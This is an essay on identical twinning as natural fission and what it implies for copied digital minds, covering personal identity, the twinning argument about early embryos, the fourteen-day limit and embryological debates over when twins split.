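# Identical Twinning as Natural Fission, and What It Implies for Copied Digital Minds

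## How is an embryo that splits like a mind that is copied?

Identical twins begin as one embryo. The fertilised egg divides into a small cluster of cells, and within about two weeks the cluster splits into two parts, each of which can grow into a child. Gilbert's textbook *Developmental Biology* (2000) puts the frequency at roughly 0.25% of human births. Philosophers call the division of one thing into two or more things of the same kind *fission*. Many of their examples are invented, such as a person whose brain surgeons divide between two bodies, but identical twinning actually happens. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued over whether it shows that an early embryo is not yet an individual human being, and over what becomes of the embryo that splits. The example has since come up in discussions of minds that might run on computers, because such a mind could also become two.

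Six days after fertilisation, the cells inside an embryo that would have formed one baby separate into two groups. Months later, a woman gives birth to two girls, Betty and Chloe.

Take Ada, a *digital mind*, meaning a mind realised by a computer program. Suppose that she thinks, remembers and wants things, and that her interests count morally (whether any program could be like this is a separate dispute). On Monday night an engineer saves all the data Ada's program would need to carry on from that moment. On Tuesday the engineer loads the data onto a second machine and starts it. The first machine has been running all along, so there are now two minds running, and each remembers living through Monday.

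The stored data are Ada's *saved state*. Saving is routine for ordinary software, because what a program is doing at a given moment is determined by the values the machine holds, and another machine with the same values will continue from the same point. Saving does not disturb the running program, and the file can be kept for years and used to start any number of copies. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, considers the same prospect for people whose brains have been scanned into a computer. If uploading works once, it seems it could work twice, on separate computers, or a billion times. Walker thinks the resulting problems about identity are no harder, and no easier, than the older puzzles about a person who moves from one body to another.

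### One thing, or two things exactly alike

"Identical" has two senses. Things are *qualitatively identical* when they resemble each other exactly, and *numerically identical* when they are, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), "one thing and not two". Either can hold without the other. Two new coins may match in every detail and still be two coins, and a pan that was cold this morning and is hot now is still the same pan.

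"Identical twins" are identical only in the first sense, and even then the term overstates their likeness. Skrzypek points out in *What Happens When the Zygote Divides?* that the two embryos share their genes but may differ epigenetically, in the chemical marks that affect which genes are active. In Ada's case, when the second machine starts, its mind matches Monday's Ada more closely than Betty will ever match Chloe, but that likeness alone does not make the two minds one.

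Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between changing and becoming someone else. When people say a friend is "not the same person" since her divorce, they mean that she has changed, and she must still exist to have changed. If a year of different work leaves Ada's two successors with different temperaments, someone may say that they have become different people, but that is a separate question from whether either of them is Ada.

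### Why the original cannot be both

Betty, grown up, sees a photograph of the embryo and says "that was me". Chloe can point at the same photograph and say the same thing. Efird and Holland (2019), in *Stages of Life*, set out the standard argument that they cannot both be right, which with the names filled in runs like this:

1. Suppose that the embryo is Betty (numerically: one and the same being at two times).
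2. Any reason to think so is an equally good reason to think that the embryo is Chloe.
3. So the embryo is Betty and the embryo is Chloe.
4. If so, Betty is Chloe.
5. But Betty is not Chloe. One can be asleep while the other is out running, and one can die while the other lives.
6. So the supposition was false, and the embryo is neither of them.

Step 4 uses the *transitivity* of identity, the principle that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. This follows from Leibniz's Law, which says that if x is y, then every property of x is also a property of y (∀x∀y[x = y → ∀F(Fx → Fy)]). Suppose that Betty is the embryo and that the embryo is Chloe. Then the embryo has the property of being Chloe. Since Betty is the embryo, Betty has that property too, so there is only one girl.

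A few philosophers disagree even here. *Plasticity, Numerical Identity, and Transitivity* argues that transitivity fails for the identity of anything other than numbers. This view also requires giving up Leibniz's Law, at least for properties such as being Chloe, and makes it hard to say what is left of the claim that Betty and the embryo are one thing.

Most of the disagreement is about step 2, which holds only if the split is *symmetrical*, meaning that neither successor has a better claim than the other to be the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the amoeba as an example of a symmetrical split. The usual asymmetrical example is the Ship of Theseus, where one ship results from gradually replacing every plank and another from reassembling the old planks, so each has a claim to be the original but on different grounds. Biologists disagree about whether the two halves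 of a human embryo are alike in the relevant way. Ada's case, as told above, looks asymmetrical, because one successor is the program that kept running on the same machine and the other was loaded from a file saved from it. But the engineer could have made the split symmetrical by shutting down the first machine and loading the file onto two new ones.

The argument works for any relation that one earlier thing can have to two later ones. The same puzzle can therefore come up for the embryo, where the relation is the growth of living cells, and for Ada, where it is the inheritance of memories, beliefs and wishes, even though the two otherwise have little in common.

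### The possible verdicts

There are only so many things to say about an original and its two successors. Skrzypek finds four main options for the embryo, with at least twelve variants. Sorted slightly differently, and with Ada alongside, they come to this:

| Verdict | The embryo | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Neither successor is the original | Betty and Chloe both begin at the split | Two new minds begin, and Ada is no more |
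| One successor is the original | The embryo lives on as Betty, and Chloe is new, or the other way round | Ada goes on running on the first machine, and the second holds a new mind |
| Both successors are the original | One human being now exists in two places | One mind now runs in two places |
| There were two from the start | Betty and Chloe shared the embryo until it split | Two minds shared one program until Monday night |

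Those who answer "neither" about the embryo disagree about whether a human being died at the split. Some say one did, while others say there was no individual human being yet, so none could die. "Neither" is an odder answer for Ada, whose program on the first machine kept running without interruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes a similar oddity for human beings. Some philosophers hold that a person survives only as long as nobody else inherits her mind at the same time. If copying a brain's total state counts as inheritance, their view implies that copying someone's brain state into another brain would kill her, even if it did her no physical harm.

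*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, compares the splitting of an embryo to a procedure proposed by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would separate the two halves of a patient's brain, attach an artificial half to each, wait for consciousness to spread across the join, and then connect the two artificial halves into a digital mind. If this worked, up to three minds would exist where there had been one. The post argues that none of them could be numerically identical to the patient. Its answer to whether an embryo survives splitting is "Maybe. Yes, and also no."

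Another Uehiro Centre post discusses a film in which the hero, played by "Arnie", acquires a copy who does not know that he is one. Drawing on an analysis of conjoined twins, its author argues that the copying produces identical twins, "like the division of the embryo", and that neither man has a greater right to the wife or the house. But the original was never destroyed, so he is in the same position as Ada's first machine. Someone who thinks the split was asymmetrical might ask why the original's unbroken history doesn't give him a better claim.

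### The embryo's first two weeks

A handful of stages come up constantly in the argument about embryos. The days are approximate and count from fertilisation.

| Stage | Days | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Zygote | 0–1 | Sperm and egg have fused into a single cell, about a tenth of a millimetre across |
| Cleavage | 1–4 | The cell divides into two, then more, with 12 to 24 hours between divisions |
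| Inner cell mass | 4–5 | A group of cells gathers inside a hollow ball and will form the baby and some of its membranes; the outer cells go towards the placenta |
| Primitive streak | 14–16 | A line of cells marks out the body's central axis, where the spinal cord and brain will form |

The embryo starts to implant in the wall of the womb from about day six, between the last two stages. Skrzypek estimates that splitting can happen at least from day two to day nine or ten, though the timing is disputed. The usual view is that an embryo can no longer split once the primitive streak has begun to form.

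People disagree about which of these stages is the point where a human being begins. *Conceptionism* is the view that a human being begins at fertilisation, so the zygote is already one. Others choose the inner cell mass, and others the events around day 14. Efird and Holland, who defend conceptionism, say that twinning is a major part of the case for the day-14 view.

Half an embryo can become a whole child because early cells can make up for missing ones, an ability that embryologists call *regulation*. Gilbert describes a 1952 experiment in which Seidel destroyed one cell of a two-cell rabbit embryo and the surviving cell produced an entire embryo. So each twin starts with a share of the original's cells and builds the rest. Ada's copy starts with all of the original's organisation but none of its matter, and copying leaves the original intact.

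### Human beings and persons

In this debate, a *human being* is a living animal of the human species, and a *person* is a being with a certain kind of mind. The best-known definition is John Locke's, on which a person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. An embryo has no mental life, so it is not a person on Locke's definition. The definition also doesn't require a person to be biologically alive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions gods and intelligent robots as possible examples. The embryo that split into Betty and Chloe was therefore at most a human being, and Ada is at most a person.

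Some philosophers define a person more broadly, as anything capable of acquiring the right mental properties, or anything that belongs to a kind whose healthy, mature members have them. A conceptionist who wants to call the zygote a person can use either definition.

Much also depends on whether anyone who is a person must always have been a person. If so, and if Locke's definition is right, then Betty was never an embryo, whatever the truth about twinning, because she began to exist later, when a mind did. If being a person is instead a condition that a thing can enter and leave, like being a student, then Betty may have been an embryo for weeks before she was a person. The arguments about twins are mostly about when a human organism begins, so anyone who applies them to Ada has to show that they still hold when there is only a mind and no organism.

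### Who the copy is, and what it is worth

It is easy to confuse the question of whether the mind on the second machine is a new person with the question of whether making it benefited Ada.

Philosophers disagree about whether Ada gains anything from her copy's pleasures if the copy is somebody else. Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks have defended the importance of identity to this question. Derek Parfit, who arrived at his view partly through the case of a person divided in two, denied its importance. He thought that *what matters in survival*, the relation that gives a person reason to care about some future being as she cares about her own future, was psychological and could hold between two different people. The post on brain twinning argues similarly that it may be unclear whether the patient survives, but if his memories, preferences and ways of thinking carry on, then on some views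 what matters to him does too.

Suppose that Ada's first machine burns out on Friday, and that Monday's file is the only backup. If the copy is a new person and only identity matters, the engineer's precaution was worth nothing to Ada, however well the copy's life goes. If Parfit is right, it was worth a good deal, at least to Ada as she was on Monday night, because everything she remembered and cared about survives in the copy. Its worth to Ada on Friday is less clear. She has had four days that the copy knows nothing about, and the copy has had days of her own, so the two now look less like one person at different times and more like twins.

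The first question, whether Betty is the embryo or someone new, applies fully to the embryo. The second hardly applies, because an embryo has no memories or plans to pass on. If what matters is the continuity of a mind, an embryo has none for splitting to preserve or destroy.

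## Does the possibility of twinning show that an early embryo is not an individual?

Most embryos never split. Suppose one of these grew into a girl called Dora. It seems natural to say that Dora was once that embryo, since nobody else has a rival claim to have been it, as Chloe does with Betty. But for about two weeks the embryo could have split, and many philosophers, theologians and scientists have concluded that it was therefore not yet an individual human being. If this *twinning argument* works, it applies to every early embryo, not only to the few that become twins.

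Guenin (2007), in *The Nonindividuation Argument Against Zygotic Personhood*, states it like this:

1. A being can be a person only if it is a human individual.
2. An early embryo is not a human individual.
3. So an early embryo is not a person.

Guenin uses "early embryo" to mean one in which the primitive streak has not yet formed, so the argument covers roughly the first 14 days. A human individual is a discrete unit of humankind, something that counts as one human being. It doesn't have to differ from other units, since we can count ball bearings even if they are exactly alike. Both sides agree that an early embryo is one *embryo*, since it has a visible boundary and a technician can count the embryos in a dish. They disagree about whether one embryo amounts to one human being. Guenin invents a defender of the argument called Nindy, who thinks the embryo is a blob as far as humankind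 goes.

Guenin himself invoked the argument in the journal *Science* in 2001 and later decided that it was unsound. He grants premise 1 for the sake of discussion. (It is narrower than Locke's definition, and it would exclude Ada whatever her mind was like, because she isn't human.) His quarrel is with premise 2, which he thinks owes much of its appeal to the biology around it. Scientists who use the argument usually explain lucidly how twinning works, add that divisibility is inconsistent with individuality, and stop there. But the added claim is metaphysics, and it needs a defence. Guenin collects three that people have offered, though hardly anyone uses all of them:

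- An individual cannot divide into surviving individuals of its own kind, and an early embryo can.
- If the embryo were a human individual, there would be nothing believable to say about what happened to it when it split.
- Each cell of a very early embryo could form a whole organism, so there is no saying yet how many individuals there are.

### How the argument developed

Efird and Holland trace the argument to a passing remark that the philosopher Peter Geach made in 1977, which Elizabeth Anscombe then developed. According to Munthe (2001), in *Divisibility and the Moral Status of Embryos*, the Catholic ethicist Joseph Donceel had made a religious version of it in the early 1970s. He argued that an embryo cannot have a soul from fertilisation, because an embryo can divide and a soul cannot. But people who believe in souls can reply that God might foresee the split and put two souls in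 the embryo at the start, or add one when the split happens. Munthe thinks that almost anything is imaginable here, and several writers have tried to restate the argument without souls.

Anscombe's *Were You a Zygote?* (1984) points out that new cells usually come from the division of old ones, whereas a zygote forms from two cells. Genetics textbooks usually describe the zygote as the beginning of a new human individual, at which point, she remarks, "they suddenly forget about identical twins". Guenin quotes her answer to the title's question, "No, I was an identical twin", and adds that she accepted that twins "jointly were once a zygote". First Things' *Sweet Reason*, a review of her essays, describes her as puzzled about the exact status of the very early embryo, but she never thought that this justified early abortion.

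Norman Ford, a Catholic priest, defended the argument at book length in *When Did I Begin?* (1988). He holds that a human person begins as a living individual that can develop towards adulthood while remaining the same individual, and that an embryo still capable of twinning is not such an individual. Smith and Brogaard (2003), in *Sixteen Days*, agree with Ford's conclusion but think he relied too much on the abilities of single cells. They list conditions for being a human being, check each stage of development against them, and conclude that a human being begins at about day sixteen. By then the embryo has gone through *gastrulation*, in which its cells migrate, fold into layers and establish the body plan.

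These writers do not all draw the same conclusion from twinning. Efird and Holland sort the conclusions into three, which have different consequences for Dora and Betty:

| Conclusion drawn from twinning | Some who draw it | Could Dora have been a zygote? | Could Betty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early embryo is not an individual at all | Peter van Inwagen | No | No |
| The zygote is an individual, but never the human being who is later born | Ford; Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer; Smith and Brogaard | No | No |
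| A zygote can be a human being, but identical twins were never zygotes | John Finnis; David Oderberg | Yes | No |

Finnis and Oderberg defend the embryo's standing, so a conceptionist can accept the last row. Only the first two rows support premise 2 or anything close to it.

### The fourteen-day limit

In the 1980s, a British committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock included a brief version of the twinning argument in its advice on research with human embryos. Parliament followed the committee's recommendation in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which prohibited keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appeared or after day 14, whichever came first. The streak was a natural marker because embryologists generally think that an embryo can no longer twin once the streak has formed.

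Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, endorsed the rule on weaker grounds. He thought day 14 was a reasonable place to draw a line, though not necessarily the only one. That justification doesn't depend on the twinning argument. But a scientist who says that research before day 14 harms no one, because there is not yet anyone to harm, needs the argument or a substitute for it. The argument became important again when embryonic stem cell research began, because the cells come from embryos about five days old. An article in The New Atlantis (2006) complained that policymakers, scientists and bioethicists were repeating the claim that a human being begins at gastrulation, despite the embryological evidence.

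### Must an individual be indivisible?

If you saw a table in half, you get two pieces of a table, not two tables. Nindy thinks that no individual can divide into surviving individuals of the same kind. Since an early embryo can, he concludes that it isn't a human individual. The vocabulary lends his view some support, since "individual" and "indivisible" share a Latin root, and medieval philosophers such as Aquinas and Duns Scotus wrote of individuals as undivided or incapable of division. Guenin suggests that we read them as meaning that an individual counts as one thing, rather than as two things stuck together. In that sense, a table is indivisible today even if someone will saw it in half tomorrow.

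Many living things are individuals even though they can divide. When a skin cell divides, two cells replace it, and nobody infers that there wasn't one cell beforehand. Bacteria and amoebae reproduce this way. If you cut a planarian flatworm in two, each half can regrow into a worm, but there was one worm before the cut. Efird and Holland add that if nothing divisible could be an individual, there would be no individual logs or nations either.

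McMahan also gives this reply, though he isn't trying to protect embryos. In *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research*, he argues that none of us ever existed as an embryo, and that killing an embryo merely prevents one of us from existing. But he accepts that an amoeba can divide and is still one amoeba until it does.

Van Inwagen supposes that he was once a mass of cells that could still have split, and asks what would have happened to him if it had. The only coherent answer he can find is that he would have ceased to exist and two new organisms would have come from his cells. He prefers to think that an embryo at this stage is "a mere virtual object". But an amoeba also ceases to exist when it divides into two new ones, and we don't conclude that it was a virtual object. If the embryo is one, something other than its ability to divide would have to explain why.

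Guenin considers how Nindy might revise the principle to say that an individual cannot, without changing, divide into things of the same kind *and the same size*. Dividing cells are no longer counterexamples, because each daughter cell has less material than the parent had after growing to divide. But each twin also starts with less material than the embryo it came from. The embryo therefore isn't divisible in the new sense either, and the revision gives no reason to deny that it is an individual.

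A more promising reply is that amoebae and flatworms are the wrong comparison, because persons by nature do not divide. Guenin answers with a case in which a surgeon splits the brain of a man called Oliver and transplants the halves into two bodies, and both patients wake up with Oliver's memories. Whoever the two patients are, Oliver was surely a person and a human individual before the operation. Munthe imagines human colonists on a distant planet whose descendants, after two million years of natural selection, reproduce by dividing as amoebae do but are like us in all other relevant ways. He asks whether we would be allowed to torture, kill and eat them.

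These cases are science fiction, and readers may distrust their reactions to them. But the cases only have to be conceivable to refute the claim that a person cannot be divisible. If Ada is a person, she is another example, since the engineer can copy her at any time.

One reply to Munthe is that divisibility wouldn't matter for the colonists, because they are conscious, but does matter for embryos, because they aren't. He answers that we would need some independent reason to think so. Ramsay (2011) makes a related point in *Twinning and Fusion as Arguments against the Moral Standing*. Someone who thinks that moral standing requires the capacity to feel already has an argument against the early embryo's standing, and facts about twinning add nothing to it. If twinning is to refute the embryo's standing by itself, defenders of the twinning argument can't rely on the embryo's inability to feel.

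Ramsay concludes that neither twinning nor the fusion of two embryos shows that an early embryo is not a distinct individual. His one reservation is that fusions producing a single child from two eggs and two sperm give some reason to doubt the early embryo's moral standing.

### Smith and Brogaard's sixteen days

Smith and Brogaard don't rely on divisibility alone, so the amoeba example is not enough to answer them. They first define a *substance* as, roughly, a single connected thing with its own outer boundary that remains the same thing as it changes. A box of wooden bricks passes this test, so they add that an organism must also be a *relatively isolated causal system*. It has a covering that shields it from outside disturbance, the events inside it stay within a tolerable range, and it has its own mechanisms for restoring order and repairing its covering.

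The one-cell zygote passes these tests too. Smith and Brogaard still deny that it is the later human being, because they think its division ends one substance and starts two, as when an amoeba divides. For the next three days they see "a sticky assemblage of 8 or 16 entities". The cells exchange no signals and are only held together by the *zona pellucida*, a thin coat left over from the egg. By day four the inner cell mass is one thing, but it cannot restore its own balance as a whole. At gastrulation there is finally one body, with a head end, a back and a front.

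Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker (2006), in *Sixteen Days?*, accept this framework for the sake of argument and try to show that it implies an individual begins at fertilisation. They point out that the zygote's coat does not divide when the zygote does, so the new cells stay inside a shared covering. These cells also go on to specialise in different, coordinated jobs. Two amoebae do neither after a division. So the first cell divisions look more like events inside one organism than like the replacement of one organism by two. They also cite research on mice which suggested that the point where the sperm enters the egg affects which cells later form the inner cell mass and which form the outer layer. If so, the cells must be exchanging information from the start.

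The coat alone does little to show that the embryo is an individual, because the box of bricks also has a covering. Whether the cells affect each other matters more. Guenin cites observations of junctions between cells at the six-cell stage, and of further connections in the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms by about day five.

Doctors sometimes remove one cell from an embryo of about eight cells for genetic testing, and many embryos survive. Jack Wilson, a philosopher of biology, thinks that removing a cell makes little difference to the others because the cells are merely stuck together. But Damschen and colleagues take the embryo's recovery as a sign that it has the kind of repair mechanism that Smith and Brogaard find missing. Guenin points out that some embryos die after the procedure and that nobody may know its full effect on the others. He suspects that "integrated"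 is a vague word, and that an embryo becomes more integrated over several days, with no single moment when it becomes integrated.

Biologists run into similar trouble when they count other living things. Guenin borrows from Wilson the example of a Michigan fungus that spreads underground over more than 35 acres. Its discoverers called it one fungus because samples from all over it have the same genome, while critics called it many because it is in disconnected pieces. Guenin thinks that it can be one unit by genome and many by function, and that an early embryo likewise belongs to several kinds of unit at once. Just after a split, there is one genomic unit but two units of the other kinds. If he is right, an embryo that is not one *functional* unit in its first few days could still be a human individual of some kind.

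An embryo would meet even a demanding standard of integration before day sixteen. Guenin argues that by the blastocyst stage the cells depend on each other and have begun to specialise. Smith and Brogaard settle on day sixteen mainly because of a further condition, which they call *non-divisibility*. The parts of a human being must be so integrated that it cannot, "in and of itself", cease to exist and be replaced by two or more things that meet the other conditions. (The phrase "in and of itself" excludes outside interference, such as a three-dimensional photocopier that turned one person into two.) Damschen and colleagues object that this condition is made to fit twinning and begs the question. Human organisms do lose the ability to divide, but that doesn't show that they never had it. Perhaps a very young organism needs great plasticity to grow into something so complicated, and loses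 it once it is no longer needed.

Smith and Brogaard admit that the comparison with amoebae casts doubt on attempts like Ford's to infer from the mere possibility of twinning that an early embryo is not an individual. They say one can still hold that the human being exists before gastrulation if one allows that human beings, like amoebae, flatworms and republics, can have the capacity to divide. A conceptionist will probably accept that readily. Smith and Brogaard do have some evidence that gastrulation matters, since splits just before it usually produce conjoined twins, with progressively worse malformations. But we would also expect this if an organism that already existed were losing its plasticity. In a note to their conclusion, they cite new evidence that the body plan starts to form at conception, and allow that the human being may begin to exist earlier than gastrulation.

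Damschen and colleagues support the embryo's individuality by comparing it to the United States in 1860, which was one country even though it could have split in two. Smith and Brogaard reply that the United States was already a country in 1860, whereas it is disputed whether the early embryo is already a human being. Their reply is fair. Comparisons with amoebae and countries answer an objection to calling the embryo an individual human being, but they give no positive reason to call it one.

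### If the embryo is neither twin

The embryo that split into Betty and Chloe cannot be both girls, and if the split was symmetrical, it is hard to see how it could be just one of them. The remaining possibility is that it ceased to exist. Kuhse and Singer find this absurd, because a human individual would have died without leaving a corpse, and they conclude that the embryo was never a human individual. Guenin answers that something can cease to exist without dying. An amoeba that divides leaves no corpse either. He quotes Parfit's remark that to regard division and death as the same is "to confuse two with zero". This does not settle whether the embryo's end would be a loss.

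Even if Kuhse and Singer were right about this embryo, someone would still have to explain how their argument applies to Dora's, which never split and so leaves no such puzzle. Ford tried to do so by claiming that we would have to call an embryo that can still twin one person and more than one at the same time. Munthe calls this "a simple lapse in logic", because being divisible is not the same as being divided. Damschen and colleagues make the same point with a stick, which is one stick until somebody breaks it. If Dora's embryo never splits, nothing interrupts its history, and it may well be the girl who is later born. Nobody can predict which embryos will split, but Munthe points out that each of them either will or won't.

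Efird and Holland set out a subtler way of getting from the possibility of twinning to a conclusion about Dora. With her name filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that Dora is the embryo.
2. The embryo could have split, and then it would have been neither of the resulting twins.
3. Dora could have been one of those twins.
4. So Dora and the embryo could have been distinct.
5. But nothing could have been distinct from itself.
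6. So Dora is not the embryo.

The weak point is step 3. Anyone who accepts step 1 will say that if the embryo had split, Dora would have split. She would have ceased to exist, and two other girls would have replaced her. So step 3 needs support that doesn't assume Dora and the embryo are different things. People say "I might have been a twin", but that is weak support. Efird and Holland mention the consequence that only people who are in fact identical twins could have been identical twins. This is surprising, but it is hard to see a contradiction in it.

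Twinning does support a narrower conclusion. If neither twin is the embryo, then Betty and Chloe were never zygotes and began to exist at the split, and Anscombe's complaint about the textbooks is justified. Guenin accepts this, and notes that some plants also begin as shoots from another plant rather than as seeds. Damschen and colleagues hold that most human beings begin at fertilisation and some twins shortly afterwards. A conceptionist who follows them gives up the claim that everyone was once a zygote, but can still believe that every zygote is a human being.

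### Cells that could each become an embryo

For the first few days, each cell of the embryo is *totipotent*, meaning it could develop into a whole organism and its placenta. Kuhse and Singer infer that an early embryo "is not one particular individual" but has the potential to become one or more.

Guenin objects that totipotency ends at about day four, so even a sound argument from it would not cover the five-day embryos used for stem cells or support a limit at day 14. He also denies that the inference is sound. A plant is one plant even if a gardener can grow another from one of its shoots. Guenin quotes Oderberg's observation that a cell's potential to become a distinct human individual does not make it one while it serves the embryo. Adults are in a similar position, at least in principle. Munthe notes that he is one man even though a procedure like the one that produced Dolly the sheep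 might turn one of his body cells into a new human being.

If Nindy said instead that a two-cell embryo is two human individuals and an eight-cell embryo is eight, he would concede that there are individuals at this stage, which he set out to deny. He would also have to explain what happened to seven of the eight when one baby was born, and his own side has objected to views on which an individual disappears without leaving a corpse.

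Smith and Brogaard use totipotency to argue against the idea that one special cell in the cluster is already the human being and the others are its surroundings. If every cell has the same abilities, none is a better candidate than the rest. This argument seems to succeed, but it leaves open that the whole cluster is the human being, which is what most conceptionists believe.

### Potential for exactly one person

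Munthe sees one more way to rescue Ford, by turning his claim about identity into a moral one. Many people think an early embryo matters because of what it can become. If that potential counted only when the embryo could become one person and no other number, an embryo that might still twin would have no moral standing, even if it never twinned.

Munthe objects that this principle goes against the usual reason for caring about potential, which is that persons are valuable and destroying an embryo prevents a valuable being from existing. On that reasoning, an embryo that might give rise to two persons has, if anything, a stronger claim than one that can give rise only to Dora. It fits the reason better to say that potential for one *or more* persons can be enough, and an embryo that can still twin has that potential.

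This works only against people who value potential for the sake of its results. Those who base respect on a being's actual wishes or interests, as Singer does, don't think potential counts, so they don't need the twinning argument to reach their view of the early embryo. Munthe also allows that the strength of an embryo's claim may vary with its chance of developing. Since many early embryos die, their claim might be weak, but that would have nothing to do with twinning.

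### What Anscombe may have meant

Philosophers disagree about what Anscombe's own argument was. On this question, Efird and Holland cite Rohrbaugh (2014), who rejects several of the usual reconstructions, both as readings of Anscombe and as arguments. On his reading, her point is that a process of creation can aim at making a thing of some kind without aiming at making any particular thing.

Perhaps a zygote is an early stage in the making of one or more human beings, and not yet one of them. Compare a potter who sits down to make a bowl. She is not yet making any particular bowl, because no bowl exists, and if there is plenty of clay she may end up with two. Halfway through, there would be no answer to which of the two she had been making all along. Fertilisation may likewise start a process that normally ends in a human being, though at the start there is no particular human being it is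 making, and it could end in Dora or in Betty and Chloe.

The amoeba example doesn't answer this version, because an amoeba is a finished thing that later divides, and Anscombe, read this way, can agree that finished things may divide. Munthe's distinction doesn't answer it either, because the claim is that the process had no particular person as its goal even when one person resulted, not that Dora's embryo is already two people.

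A conceptionist can still say that a human being is fully made at fertilisation and only grows afterwards. If so, a particular human being existed from the first day, and its capacity to split is no stranger than an amoeba's. This version of the argument therefore needs a reason to think that the zygote is unfinished. The possibility of twins can't provide that reason without again assuming that human beings are indivisible. The reason would have to come from how the cells of an early embryo behave, and whether they already work together as one organism.

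## When do embryos split, and are the two halves alike?

Nobody has watched a human embryo split in the womb. Doctors first see twins weeks later, on a scan, so biologists have had to infer the timing of the split from the membranes around the babies. Each baby grows inside a fluid-filled sac, the *amnion*, which is surrounded by the *chorion*, a membrane that helps to form the placenta. Some identical twins each have their own placenta and sac, and a few share both. About 70% of naturally conceived identical pairs share a placenta but have separate sacs (O'Keeffe and Mendz, 2025, *Twinning and Individuation*).

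### Corner's timetable

In 1955 the embryologist George Corner proposed that these arrangements depend on when the embryo splits. If it splits in its first days, before its cells have begun to specialise, each half can build a complete set of membranes. By about day five the outer cells are developing into the placenta, so if the inner cell mass divides then, the twins will share a placenta, though each can still form its own amniotic sac. Once that sac has formed, a split leaves both twins inside it. A still later, incomplete split produces conjoined twins.

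| What the twins share | Day of the split, Corner (1955) | Day of the split, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither placenta nor sac | 1 | 1–3 |
| Placenta only | 5–7 | 4–7 |
| Placenta and sac | 15 | 8–14 |
| Placenta, sac and part of the body (conjoined) | Not listed separately | After the primitive streak begins |

Identical twins make up roughly 0.25% of all births, but they are more common after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors transfer an embryo from the laboratory to the womb. *Monozygotic dichorionic-diamniotic pregnancies following single frozen-thawed blastocyst transfer* (Li, Shen and Sun, 2020) reports an identical-twin rate of 2.8% after the transfer of a single thawed blastocyst.

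The twinning argument depends on the lower rows of the table, because it covers only the time when an embryo can still split. If embryos can split as late as day ten, the argument covers most of the period in which British law lets scientists keep them, but if none split after the first day, it covers almost none of that period.

### Herranz's objections

Corner's model is now standard in textbooks, but Herranz (2013) argues in *The timing of monozygotic twinning* that it is a reasonable guess that people came to treat as fact. Corner first suggested part of it in 1922, at the end of an article on pig twins, and called it speculation. Embryologists had previously thought that two embryos would share an amnion if they formed close together inside one blastocyst, but not if they formed further apart. In 1955 Corner still conceded that specimens early enough to confirm his theory directly were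 rare, and all of his own dated from after the split. Benirschke, a leading authority on the placenta, published a diagram of the timing in 1965, with question marks, to draw attention to how little anyone knew. His 1973 version left out the question marks, and Herranz finds no good reason for the change.

Herranz thinks the model becomes harder to believe the later the split. In the first days, the two groups of cells would share the coat left over from the egg, where early embryonic cells tend to stick together, so it is unclear why they would not merge again. By days 8 to 12, the future body is a disc of cells on the floor of the amniotic cavity, and nobody has explained what would cut the disc in two or how the halves would move apart. If the cut ran lengthwise, the left half would also have to grow a new right side. In mice, the disc has an elaborate chemical organisation by this stage,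 which makes a second body axis unlikely.

These are gaps in an explanation, and embryos could split even if nobody can yet explain how. Herranz's stronger point is that nobody had recorded an embryo splitting, although IVF laboratories had examined a great many, some with time-lapse cameras.

He suggests that the zygote's first division, about 24 hours after the sperm enters, sometimes produces two new zygotes instead of two ordinary cells. Two embryos then grow side by side in one coat. The twins share a placenta if their outer layers fuse, and have separate placentas if they don't. The distance between the inner cell masses determines whether they also share a sac. On this theory embryos never split, which would explain why nobody has seen it happen.

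But IVF laboratories have not followed twin embryos growing side by side from the first day either. Herranz replies that crowding inside the coat would make them hard to see. He cites a 2012 report of two separate blastocysts inside one coat, which fits his theory but would also fit an early split of Corner's kind. His theory must also explain why two tightly packed groups of cells don't merge into one embryo, the same difficulty he raised for Corner.

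If Herranz is right, there is never an embryo of several cells that could become either one child or two. O'Keeffe and Mendz, who favour a similar theory, conclude that twinning is a variation in fertilisation and that no existing individual divides. This may be too quick, because one zygote still gives way to two, and anyone who thinks the first was already a human being has to say what became of it. Herranz can answer that the first cell division is the last event of fertilisation. A conceptionist who adopts this answer would have to say that Dora, who was never a twin, began as a two-cell embryo, not a zygote.

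### What laboratories have and haven't seen

To show that one cell from a human embryo could become a baby, someone would have to remove the cell, transfer it to a womb and wait for a birth. O'Keeffe and Mendz know of no report that anyone has done so. The experiments they review all stopped in the dish:

- One team separated six four-cell embryos into single cells. Most of the cells grew into small blastocysts with an inner cell mass. The team at first called the cells totipotent, and later only "potentially totipotent".
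- Another team took one cell from each of 28 embryos that had reached six to ten cells. Fifteen produced only the outer tissue that goes towards the placenta, and the rest stopped growing sooner.
- A third team divided embryos into two groups of cells. Of the groups from embryos with six to eight cells, 16 of 24 reached the blastocyst stage or the one before it. Only 5 of 26 did so when the embryos had two to five cells. None grew any further.

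In other mammals, single cells have produced offspring only when they came from embryos of eight cells or fewer. This supports O'Keeffe and Mendz's criticism of writers who claimed, without evidence from mammals, that any cell of a two-week embryo could become a whole embryo. But a twin need not grow from a single cell. O'Keeffe and Mendz accept that a detached group of cells might have everything it needs, and that these experiments don't rule out Corner's original proposal.

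They think pregnancies that don't fit the timetable are better evidence against it. Some conjoined twins have separate sacs, although according to the timetable they split after the sac had formed. A review found 31 cases between 2000 and 2017 in which fraternal twins, who come from two eggs, shared a placenta. Since no embryo split in those cases, a shared placenta can't always be the result of a split. This supports Herranz's claim that outer layers can fuse.

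Li and colleagues found 13 pregnancies, among 2,510 cases, in which a single blastocyst had produced identical twins with separate placentas. On Corner's timetable, a blastocyst is too old to split into such twins. Jin, Han and Zenker (2024), in *Cellular mechanisms of monozygotic twinning*, interpret these pregnancies as a sign that embryos may split even after the blastocyst has formed. O'Keeffe and Mendz reply that the supposedly single blastocyst may already have been two embryos when the doctor transferred it. If so, the split may have happened when Corner said it did but gone unnoticed.

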